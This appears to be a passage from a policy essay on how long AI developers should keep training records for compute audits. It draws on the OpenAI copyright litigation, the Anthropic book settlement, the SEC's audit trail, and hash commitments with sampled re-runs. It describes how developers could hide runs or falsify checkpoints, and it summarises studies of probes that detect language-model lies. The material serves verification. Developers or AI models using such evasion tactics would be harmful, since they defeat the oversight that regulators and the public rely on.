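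OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she declined within days. It then went to Sidney Stein, the district judge who oversees the case, who upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If he is right, the chats users don't delete are a biased sample of all chats.

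The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the court approved on 9 October. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan describe the terms in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The duty ended as of 26 September, after four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, an exception that eased the conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts at listed domains.

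### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The publishers had to seek access to the retained logs separately. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, its own account of the case, that the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after de-identifying them.

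Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he found the reduced sample, the de-identification and the protective order sufficient protection. He also rejected OpenAI's argument that the court had to choose the least burdensome method.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objects to a further order that also gave the 20 million logs to the authors suing the company. Once one litigant has obtained an archive, the next can get it more easily, because the company can no longer argue that preparing it would cost too much.

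The most detailed account of what went wrong is a motion for sanctions that the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), filed on 9 July. It presents one side's case, and the public version has many redactions. The publishers say OpenAI first produced the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand for every conversation. Wang called that version "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable one on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

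The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% of the sample, although those two figures add up to a little under 9%.

According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. OpenAI had compiled these logs for its own tests, in two collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations. The publishers say it had de-identified the larger collection by June 2023, long before it told the court that de-identifying 20 million conversations would be slow and expensive.

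Wang put off a decision on sanctions in March. The July motion asks the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, to treat frequent copying of the publishers' work in ChatGPT's answers as established, to tell the jury about the deletions, and to make OpenAI pay the publishers' costs. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026), and defended its conduct as routine practice in a heavily fought lawsuit (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. It has not decided the case itself either, in which the authors asked on 4 September for judgment without a trial (Authors Guild, 2026).

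### What carries over to training records

A court or regulator that wanted training records would face some of the same choices about sampling, de-identification and access as one that wanted chat logs, although chat logs are not evidence about compute.

Cutting the sample from 120 million to 20 million conversations probably reduced the precision of the publishers' estimates only a little. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 repeats a news article. A random sample of 20 million would then contain about 200 matches, with a 95% margin of error of about 28, or twice the square root of 200. A sample of 120 million would contain about 1,200, with a margin of about 70. Six times as many private conversations would reduce the relative error from about 14% to 6%.

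Missing records can distort an estimate more than a small sample size does. If the 5% of conversations that OpenAI deleted contained matches ten times as often as the rest, the original sample would have held 290 matches. After ordinary conversations replaced the deleted ones, it would hold 200, almost a third fewer. A larger sample with the same gap would be just as misleading. An inspector who selects training segments should have them copied or locked the same day, so that the developer's routine deletions or tampering can't alter the sample.

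De-identification is harder to apply to training data than to chat logs. De-identified training data can still be searched for repeated articles if the articles stay legible, but re-running the training requires the original tokens. Protecting training data therefore depends mostly on restricting who can read it. OpenAI says its access controls stop the *Times* from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant to the case. A court can punish someone who violates a protective order by leaking a training recipe, but rivals who learn the recipe will still know it.

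Archived records can also be kept in a form that is hard to use. The publishers allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions after the first lawsuit, making them unsearchable. OpenAI's witness had told the court that retrieving and unpacking even the 20 million logs would take substantial time and money. A developer could likewise comply with a duty to "retain" seven petabytes of checkpoints by keeping them in cold storage, even if an inspector could not load any of them in a reasonable time. A retention duty should set a deadline for producing a usable copy.

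### A locked room for the training data

In the same lawsuit, OpenAI did let the publishers examine training records. In 2024 it agreed to make the pretraining data for ChatGPT's models available for inspection. That September, Wang ordered it to set up what the parties call the sandbox, a room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops OpenAI provided. Wang described the sandbox as a "very tightly controlled environment".

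The arrangement kept the data on OpenAI's premises, but it left the inspectors dependent on OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said the company refused to install some of their software and shut down running searches. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had asked for a change to that machine's setup, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the inspectors should not have been saving their work. It said that no data was lost and that the inspectors only had to rerun the searches.

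In either version, the company under inspection ran the machines that held the inspectors' findings, so outsiders could not easily tell an ordinary technical mistake from sabotage. A backup of the inspectors' results, held by a neutral technician, would have prevented most of the argument without taking any training data out of the room.

The inspection also began with incomplete information about OpenAI's ability to search its training data. OpenAI had told the court that it lacked tools to search the datasets efficiently. According to the publishers, it had already searched them for the *Times*'s articles, and it produced some of the results in June 2025, nine months after the hearing. The publishers want compensation for the flights, experts and negotiations that they say those results would have made unnecessary. An inspector would do well to ask for the developer's existing analyses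 before the raw data, since they may answer the question sooner and expose less, but would still need some access to the data to check them.

Inspectors may not find records even when they have access to them. In May 2026 OpenAI said the collection of 78 million chats, which the publishers had spent months demanding, had been on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers say OpenAI either buried it there or didn't know it was there. An index of the files would have prevented the dispute.

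### OpenAI's deleted books

Two of OpenAI's training datasets were not in the room in San Francisco because the company had deleted them in the summer of 2022. OpenAI had built them from books it downloaded from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. It called them Books1 and Books2 in public and LibGen1 and LibGen2 internally, according to a court filing by the authors suing it (Class Plaintiffs, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). OpenAI told the authors about the deletion in March 2024.

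The parties dispute whether OpenAI should have foreseen a lawsuit when it deleted its datasets of LibGen books. The plaintiffs point out that OpenAI consulted its outside litigation lawyers first, and that these are the only training datasets it says it has ever deleted. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) answered that it removed the books in July 2022, that the last model trained on them was GPT-3.5, and that no model it now offers was trained on books from LibGen. It said it deleted them because of "non-use". The authors' suits began in 2023.

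In October 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the disputed internal messages about the deletion and related subjects, finding that they were not legal advice (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025)). In November she ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep its lawyers' advice on the deletion secret, partly because it had made its own good faith an issue in the case. Stein set the November ruling aside entirely on 6 February 2026. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* explains that he reasoned that saying a dataset was no longer in use reveals no legal advice, and that denying wilful infringement is different from claiming to have acted in good faith. OpenAI told the court that it would offer no evidence at trial about its state of mind.

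Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 a work. Stein's decision protected the lawyers' advice but did not settle whether OpenAI had destroyed evidence it was required to keep. In their July 2026 motion, the publishers mentioned that the authors planned a separate motion on that point.

*Deletion Is Not Infringement* (2025), a post on the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, defends the deletion. It argues that deleting a copy is the opposite of making one, and notes that American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. This is a good answer to the charge of infringement, but not to the complaint about lost evidence. A company may have good reason to delete pirated books and still have a duty to keep proof of which books it had.

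A developer in that position could keep a list of titles and a hash of each file, and ask the other side or a court for agreement before deleting anything. An author with the same pirated file could then check for a matching hash. A match would help prove which books the developer had copied, though not how it had used them in training.

### Anthropic's duty to destroy

A settlement between authors and Anthropic shows how to write down both duties in advance. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent research library was a separate use that copyright law did not excuse. Anthropic settled that September. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers an agreed list of registered books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate collections, LibGen and Pirate Library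 Mirror. In a statement welcoming the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the Association of American Publishers (AAP) said Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for nearly half a million books.

Anthropic also has to destroy the original files and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies", meaning those it obtained through a file-sharing network. Other people may need the same files as evidence. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) explains that the settlement leaves open any claim about what Anthropic's models produce, and that owners of books outside the agreed list keep all their rights. If Anthropic destroyed the files while such a claim was pending or foreseeable, a court could penalise it for losing evidence.

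The parties resolved this by putting the duty to preserve the files before the duty to destroy them. Anthropic has to destroy the files within 30 days of final judgment or of the expiry of its duties to preserve them for litigation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). The deadline presumably runs from whichever comes later. Anthropic must then certify the destruction in writing, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes. New copyright suits are still possible, so the 30 days may not start for years, and until then Anthropic has to store files it has no right to use.

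Destroying the library files will also remove a way to test one of Anthropic's statements. In the settlement, the company certified that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. An outsider could test that by comparing the library files with the stored training data, but once the files are destroyed, this will be possible only if somebody has kept hashes or an independent copy.

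The same clause could obstruct a compute audit. If a developer under similar terms had trained an internal research model on pirated books, the tokenised text in its training transcript would probably count as a copy that the developer had to destroy. An inspector could then no longer re-run the segments that used that text. A statutory retention duty might not postpone the destruction, because the clause's exception may cover only duties to preserve evidence for litigation. Ropes & Gray describe it in those terms, whereas the authors' lawyers described it more broadly as covering "legal preservation obligations". A retention statute could specify which duty prevails and let an inspector re-run the affected segments before the developer destroys the text.

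## Deciding which records to keep and for how long

A retention statute causes fewer conflicts with privacy law and court orders if it names the records it covers. To choose those records, drafters can ask which false claim each one would expose that a less sensitive record would not. If nobody can name such a claim, the developer shouldn't have to keep the record, even if an inspector wants to read it. Otherwise, the developer should keep it for as long as someone may need to check the claim.

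Claims about the compute a model took, the number of runs and the training data matter most for rules on large training runs.

### Total compute

Suppose the developer in the worked example reports 5×10²⁵ operations, half the true total. A written summary would only repeat the false figure. The cluster accounts would show about 70 million chip-hours, twice what the reported total needs if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, but the developer could claim they ran at only 20%. To refute that, an inspector has to re-run a segment between consecutive checkpoints with the recorded settings and confirm that it takes 10²³ operations. If the developer handed over hashes of 1,000 checkpoints during training, the inspector can then multiply 10²³ by 1,000 to get the true total of 10²⁶.

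The checkpoints, data and settings therefore reveal a lie that the cluster accounts can't, but a single inspection provides most of this benefit. Once enough segments have matched, the remaining petabytes of records add little further evidence.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), re-running parts of a training run can verify "practically all properties" of it. The paper also notes that chips that log their weights, as in Shavit's design, could save either a short hash or a full copy. The hash is enough to expose a forged checkpoint if the developer still has to produce the real one, so a retention duty would not need to cover full copies saved by the chips.

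### Number of runs

Cluster accounts are much better for finding an undeclared run than checkpoints from a declared one, which are no help, and they are especially useful if each job also leaves a receipt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme called compute accounting, in which the system issues a certificate for each piece of work that records the compute used. If the inspector knows how many chips there are and the developer says they were almost always busy, the developer can account for all that compute only by disclosing every certificate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes combining receipts in the same way to support a negative claim, such as that a company trained no model above a threshold.

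The accounts need to be nearly complete. A company with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours available a year, and the run in the worked example would take only 8% of them. If receipts covered 95% of the total, the missing 44 million chip-hours would be enough for a hidden run of 6×10²⁵ operations at 40% of peak speed, but not for one of 10²⁶.

A developer might also split one run into ten and declare each one a new model. Shavit's check on starting weights would detect this without any stored checkpoints, as long as the developer keeps each run's random seed and a hash of its starting weights.

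### Training data

A developer might claim that it did not train on a certain pirate library or on any of its users' conversations. Searching the raw data is the surest way to test such a claim, and hashes are no substitute. This is a reason to keep the raw data, although it is the worst record to keep for the people whose details are in it. An inspector who wants to check such a claim should do so during the same inspection as the re-run.

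Other facts about the data fit in a very small file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists claims that a developer can sign and bind to a hash of the finished model. The claims include dataset identifiers and hashes, sampling rules, code versions, start and end times, and a checksum of the training log. The developer includes only hashes of the learning schedule and random seeds, so the file does not reveal them. A signed list like this would expose a developer that later swapped one dataset for another, but not one that described its data falsely from the start.

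### Three retention periods

The records fall into three tiers. The developer keeps summaries, totals and hashes for years, cluster and power accounts for an intermediate period, and everything needed for a re-run only until an inspector has finished. The table applies these tiers to the worked example. The ten-year period matches the Code of Practice, while the three-year and twelve-month periods are judgements that a legislature could reasonably change.

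| Record | Size | Sensitivity | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary, compute totals, list of runs | Megabytes at most | Low, though a total beside a loss figure indicates efficiency | Ten years from first supply on the EU market |
| Hashes of 1,000 checkpoints and 1,000 data segments | About 64 kilobytes | Very low | Ten years from first supply on the EU market |
| Chip-hours, power use, times of restarts | Megabytes to gigabytes | Moderate: number of chips, efficiency, dates | Three years from the end of the run |
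| Settings and code for a re-run | Kilobytes to megabytes | High: recipe | Until the inspection is over, at most twelve months from the end of the run |
| Step-by-step log | 1 gigabyte | High: recipe | Same as settings |
| Ordered token data | 133 terabytes | Very high: recipe and personal data | Same as settings |
| Checkpoints with optimizer state | 7 petabytes | Very high: the model itself, and possibly personal data | Same as settings |
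| Notes on crashes and design choices | Megabytes | High: recipe | No duty |

Cluster accounts are kept longer than checkpoints because a secret model may be discovered only when it goes on sale or an employee reports it. Keeping them for three years would cover a release delayed by a year or two. The developer should remove engineers' names from the accounts at the start.

Crash notes fail the test. They are among the most useful records to a rival, and any false claim about compute they can be used to catch could also be caught with a plain list of restarts. The developer can still keep them for its own engineers.

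The drawback of these periods is that someone who begins in year five to doubt the developer's account of its data will find an inspector's report and a set of hashes, but no data to search. A legislature that can't accept this could lengthen the period for the data alone, but it would then have to justify the longer period to a privacy regulator.

### Failed runs and small experiments

Developers also use a lot of compute on runs that never become products. If the developer in the worked example used another 10²⁶ operations on failed runs and small experiments, accounts that omitted this work would leave 70 million chip-hours unexplained, enough to train a second model of the same size. The record-keeping duty therefore has to cover this work in some form, even though records of small runs can reveal how the developer's method scales.

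The developer can record the compute without the results. For each job, it would keep the chip-hours, the start and end times, and hashes of the settings and of the starting and final weights, but not the loss. Each record might take 500 bytes, so records of a million experiments would fit in half a gigabyte. Combining small jobs into weekly totals would save very little space and would let a developer hide a large run by splitting it into small jobs.

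Restarts within a run need similar treatment. Suppose the worked example had 35 restarts, roughly as many as Meta's OPT run, and each lost 2,000 steps. The chips would then do 7% more work than the 6ND formula gives. An auditor might mistake the extra work for a hidden run of 7×10²⁴ operations. Records of when each restart happened and which step training resumed from would explain the gap, and the auditor doesn't need to know what went wrong.

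A developer could also avoid inspection of a run by calling it a failure, so inspectors should be free to pick segments from failed runs too. The developer must then keep those transcripts until the inspector has chosen. This is a burden, because many developers would otherwise delete them within days to free disk space. Quick selection by the inspector therefore matters even more here than for the main run.

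### When more computing can replace a record

An auditor with more computing power needs fewer checkpoints. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies this idea to fine-tuning. Its system, AFTUNE, divides training into blocks of layers and steps and stores only the states at the edges of each block. The auditor recomputes the states inside.

In the worked example, saving a checkpoint at every step would take 7 exabytes, a thousand times the archive assumed so far. Saving one every 10,000 steps would reduce the archive to 700 terabytes, but re-running each segment would then take 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips at peak speed would need almost 12 days, instead of just over one. Small hardware differences would also have longer to accumulate, so the inspector would have to accept a looser match.

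Auditors of finished models face a similar choice. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines it with simulated audits. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model's internal activity the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size, which stood in for the auditor's compute. They compared combinations that gave the same accuracy to find how much of one resource could replace another.

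In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor with this task could give up that access and ask for more queries instead.

That exchange failed when a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. It improved only when given the model's raw scores and internal activity.

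Probes for detecting lies by language models worked better with records of one internal layer, but gained little from more layers. Probes given 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers had an average AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes given 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the AUC was 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral was the exception among the four models, because more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained to detect, with an average AUC of 0.67 instead of 0.99.

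None of these audits tested a claim about training compute. In two of the three, the audited models were tiny classifiers, and the researchers always knew the right answer, which a real auditor does not. In the study, "compute" means the size of the probe, at most 200,000 parameters, which has little to do with the thousand chips an inspector might need for a re-run. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to training data, weights and logs. Until someone does, their results can't be used to estimate how training records trade off against compute.

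### How the risk builds up over time

A simple model helps in setting the periods. Let h be the yearly chance of a breach, V₀ the harm that a theft would do on the first day, and H the time in which that harm falls by half. The expected loss over T years is then

L(T) = h · V₀ · (H / ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−T/H))

If the harm never fades, the expected loss is h · V₀ · T. For illustration, the table assumes a 2% yearly chance of breach and a recipe that loses half its value each year.

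| Kept for | Expected loss from a recipe | Expected loss from personal data whose harm does not fade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.5% of initial value | 0.5% of initial harm |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2% |
| 3 years | 2.5% | 6% |
| 10 years | 2.9% | 20% |

(The last figure is slightly above the 18% chance of at least one theft in ten years because the model counts a second theft as new harm.)

Half of the expected ten-year loss from the recipe comes in the first year. Cutting its retention from ten years to three would remove only about an eighth of that loss, while cutting it to three months would remove about five-sixths. For recipes, a developer gains most from strong security in the first months and an early inspection. With personal data, the risk grows by the same amount every year, so the deletion date matters much more. A ten-year archive can still put the people in its data at risk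 even if the technology in it is obsolete.

The one-year half-life is an assumption, but Patel and Han's experiments allow a rough check. If the gains they measured from better data and better model design multiply, a developer using the recipe from six years earlier would need about 44 times the compute, which means the recipe's relative efficiency halved every 1.1 years. The experiments used small models and public recipes, and a recipe's value to a rival may not fall in proportion to its efficiency. METR's finding that OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026 suggests that know-how may now age more quickly, though an idea that no competitor has rediscovered keeps its value.

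The half-life of know-how makes a large difference. If it were five years, the ten-year loss from the recipe would be 10.8%, with only about a sixth of that in the first year. For drafters who think know-how lasts that long, the deletion date matters almost as much for recipes as for personal data.

Some personal data, such as an old address or a cancelled card number, becomes less harmful over time, but medical details and children's names may not. Checkpoints are hard to classify because they lose commercial value quickly, but one that could help someone build a weapon may remain dangerous long after nobody would pay to use it.

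### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American financial regulators have already had to cut back an archive that grew too large, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks orders and trades across the US stock and options markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed it in 2010, after a market plunge known as the Flash Crash exposed the weakness of earlier records. The original plan required brokers to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number.

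The SEC has since removed these details in stages. From 2020, brokers could send a scrambled version of the Social Security number, which the system turns into a customer code. The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025), issued that February, let brokers stop reporting the names, addresses and birth years of people with US tax or Social Security numbers. A regulator who needs a name now has to ask the broker, who must still keep it. The SEC acknowledged in the order that this would "negatively impact regulatory efficiency" but judged that the benefit of collecting the details no longer justified the risk of a breach. In January 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) made the change permanent, extended it to foreign customers and companies, and required the deletion of details already in the system.

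In its *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (September 2025), the SEC also shortened the retention periods, mainly to save money. It had expected the archive to grow to 29 petabytes, but by 2025 the operator projected more than 1,000. Storage made up about 40% of the monthly cloud bill.

| Data | Earlier rule | What the order allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most trading data | Directly searchable for six years | Slower storage after three years, deletion after five |
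| Options market makers' quotes | Directly searchable for six years | Deletion after one year |
| Interim versions of processed data | Slower storage after 15 days | Deletion after 15 days |

The SEC drew on experience of which records regulators used. Nobody had used the older interim data in nearly five years, and regulators were unlikely to want a market maker's quotes after one year. An AI retention law could make this kind of review easier by requiring a log of the records inspectors open and setting a fixed date for dropping those they never use.

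SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw opposed the February 2025 relief. "We are wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime," she said in a statement quoted in Grygo's *The SEC is exempting personal data from the CAT process*. She feared that regulators would lose time during a crisis, when delay costs investors money. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the later amendment, arguing that thieves could still steal the same details from banks and brokers. The SEC answered that the exchanges could at least remove the risk under their own control. It conceded that some foreign customers might have several codes, and that regulators would find it harder to link those codes without names.

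Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) defends the audit trail by citing the case of Lawrence Billimek, whom the SEC charged with tipping off a trader about his employer's upcoming trades. The scheme made at least $47 million. The case is good evidence for keeping linked trading records but weaker evidence for storing names with them, since the customer codes connect one person's trades across brokers even without names.

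The codes also have a weakness. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, pointed out that an attacker could reverse the scrambled values by guessing, as with hashed phone numbers, because there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers. The SEC kept the values, in an isolated database, because the system could not recognise a returning customer without them.

The dispute continues. In July 2026 the American Securities Association cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof that personal data still posed a risk (Randall, 2026, *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*). In November the SEC proposed taking over the whole system from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, with comments due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*).

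The CAT is a better precedent for removing names than for deleting checkpoints. When it dropped customers' names, the brokers still had them and were still legally required to produce them. If a developer deletes a segment of its training data, there may be no other copy in the same order. A legislature can cut a central archive quite freely while the original records survive elsewhere, but someone should check the last copy of a record before the legislature allows it to be deleted.

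### Ending or suspending a period

The developer should normally keep checkpoints and data only until the inspection ends. The inspector would sign a report listing the hashes of the segments tested and confirming that they matched. The developer would then delete the files and certify the deletion. It could delete segments not selected for testing as soon as the selection was final. If a re-run failed, the developer would keep that segment and its neighbours until the two sides had explained the difference.

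The table sets a limit of twelve months because a slow inspector could otherwise prolong the risk indefinitely. The limit gives a developer a reason to stall, so any delay the developer causes should extend it.

An investigation should suspend deletion, but only of the records it needs. Investigators looking into a hidden run, for example, need the accounts for every chip but have little use for the token data of the declared run. The order suspending deletion should name the model, the records and the suspected false claim, and should expire after perhaps six months unless an independent body renews it. Courts can impose their own holds, and a retention statute should let those holds override its deletion dates.

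A suspension cannot preserve records that have already been deleted. A developer that learned of a complaint the day after passing its inspection could lawfully delete the whole transcript before the regulator read the complaint. The statute could prevent this by requiring 30 days' notice before deletion. At a 2% yearly chance of breach, keeping the records for the extra 30 days would add about 0.16 percentage points to the risk of theft.

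## Keeping fingerprints and a random sample in place of everything

The schedule above lets a developer delete most files within a year and keep only their hashes for ten years. This works only if the developer hands over the hashes before it knows what an inspector will check, and the inspector uses the files before they are deleted.

### Committing to a run

Before hashing each checkpoint and each batch of training data, the developer adds a salt, a secret random value that prevents anyone from guessing the contents from the hash. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that one specialised chip could recover text shorter than about seven tokens from an unsalted hash in a month. The developer has to store each salt with its file, because nobody can recompute the hash without the salt.

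Next, the developer hashes each salted file and joins the hashes in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of them into one. Suppose there are four checkpoints, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one, then hashes the results for A and B together to get a joint value, and does the same for C and D. Hashing the two joint values together gives the root of the tree. To prove later that C was in the tree, the developer hands over C with its salt, the hash of D, and the joint value for A and B. The inspector hashes C with its salt, combines the result with the hash of D, then combines that with the joint value for A and B, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The inspector never sees A, B or D, but a change to any of the four files would have changed the root.

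In the worked example, the hashes of 1,000 checkpoints take up 32 kilobytes, while the checkpoints themselves take up 7 petabytes. Proving that one checkpoint belongs to the tree takes ten further hashes, or 320 bytes. A separate hash for each of the million batches would add 32 megabytes. Hashing is also fast enough to keep up with training. On 100,000 chips, training would last about 29 days, with 42 minutes between checkpoints. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single mid-range programmable chip can hash about 410 gigabits a second, so it would finish a 7-terabyte checkpoint in a little over two minutes.

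*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), written for Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, specifies what such a tree should contain. The general part covers the model's architecture, the training method, the random seeds and a numbered list with a hash of every training item. For each checkpoint, the tree records the step number, the weights, any optimizer state, and the numbers of the items used before the next checkpoint. The developer signs the root. Because the tree has separate branches, an inspector can check one segment without seeing the data for the others.

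Finally, the developer submits the root to a regulator or a timestamping service, which records the date. A root submitted at the end of training shows only that the files existed by then, and the developer could have had months to fabricate them. It is better to submit roots during training. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, propose one root for each epoch, or pass through the training data. Large language models are trained on most of their data only once, so a daily root would suit them better, and 29 daily roots would take up less than a kilobyte.

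Shavit's idea of committing to the data before training starts becomes stronger if the data also determines the random seed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, calculate the seed as

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, ∘ means placing one value after another, and r is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce an unrelated order, so a developer could not finish a run and then look for a more presentable dataset to fit it. The method needs a complete dataset, or at least large complete portions of one, before training on it begins, which rules out reinforcement learning.

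### Why the files still matter

Suppose a regulator begins to doubt checkpoint 400 in year five, after the developer has deleted it. The developer can still produce the checkpoint's hash and show that the hash belongs to the tree. But with no file to check against the hash, the regulator learns only that a file with that hash once existed, not whether it came from the training described.

Cankaya and colleagues accept that the developer must therefore store everything hashed for as long as the agreement requires. Their design hashes all the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre. A device on the outgoing cables computes the hashes and sends them to the inspector, who can later demand the data behind any of them. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to alter it. Both sides contribute to the random numbers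 that the device writes into the spare fields of each data packet, where the developer might otherwise hide a message.

A developer serving a chatbot from a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Cost is not the main objection, because the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and more efficient packing could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude. The archive would contain every answer the chatbot gave in a year, and adding the users' questions would take little extra space.

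Because logs take up so little space, a developer might offer to keep them instead of the files. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether that would be enough. They trained small neural networks and recorded statistics about every step, such as the loss and the size of the update. They simulated a cheat who stops training early and fills the rest of the log by repeating genuine readings with a little noise added. Given one genuine log and one false one, three kinds of anomaly detector rated the false one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. Re-running segments of the training did expose the false runs, so an inspector needs at least some checkpoints and the data that goes with them.

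### Checking early and deleting

The first way out is the early inspection that the schedule assumes, after which only the inspector's signed result and the hashes remain. If a share p of the segments is false and the inspector re-runs k of them, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The number of segments needed depends on how much of the run is false, and hardly at all on the run's length. The table shows what an inspector would need in the worked example for a 95% chance of finding a false segment. The last column assumes a thousand chips at peak speed.

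| Share of segments that are false | Segments to re-run | Checkpoints needed | Token data needed | Time to re-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 10 (70 terabytes) | 0.7 terabytes | 6 days |
| 10% | 29 | 57 (400 terabytes) | 4 terabytes | 34 days |
| 1% | 300 | 510 (3.6 petabytes) | 40 terabytes | 347 days |

The top row is often the relevant one for a compute audit. If a developer reported half its true compute by halving the number of steps in every segment, every segment would be false, and re-running any one of them would expose the misreporting. Finding a falsehood that affects 1% of the segments, as in the bottom row, would take 3×10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the original run.

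Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with experiments in which they re-ran ten segments. When 10% of a run was false, at most 35% of such runs should have passed according to the formula, and between 31% and 49% did. When 30% was false, the limit was 3%, and 2% to 4% passed. The 49% came from one type of network and was mostly due to unlucky draws. The models had at most 500,000 parameters, a millionth of the number in the worked example, but the formula describes sampling and doesn't depend on model size.

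Checking a random sample assumes that the cheating affects many segments, but Berghoff describes a developer who falsifies only one. The developer records an ordinary number of steps for that segment, although the model went through many more between the two checkpoints, so a single false entry could hide a great deal of undeclared training. If the inspector re-runs five segments out of 1,000, the chance of picking the false one is 0.5%. An inspector can improve those odds by also choosing segments in which the weights moved unusually far, though Berghoff points out that a careful cheat could spread the movement over neighbouring segments. The cluster accounts are a useful second check because the extra training would still use chip-hours.

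Penalties can also make up for a small number of checks. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to train a model. The company puts down a deposit, which it loses if its work fails a re-run check. In the paper's cost model, the deposit needed to make cheating unprofitable was about $490 if inspectors re-ran 5% of the training and about $2,440 if they re-ran 1%. A legislature could use fines in the same way, although the calculation assumes that the developer cares only about money.

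Once the developer deletes the files after an early check, nobody can repeat the test. Everyone who comes later has to take the inspector's word for the result, even if the inspector was careless or corrupt. Using more segments doesn't solve this problem.

### Keeping segments drawn at random

The second option is to keep a random part of the transcript, which someone else can re-run years later. In the procedure Nguyen and colleagues describe, the developer first commits to a stretch of training. A random draw, based on a number that nobody could have known beforehand, then determines which segments to keep. The developer deletes the others and moves on to the next stretch. In their calculations, this reduced the storage needed at any one time to between a fifth and a seventeenth of the full set of checkpoints.

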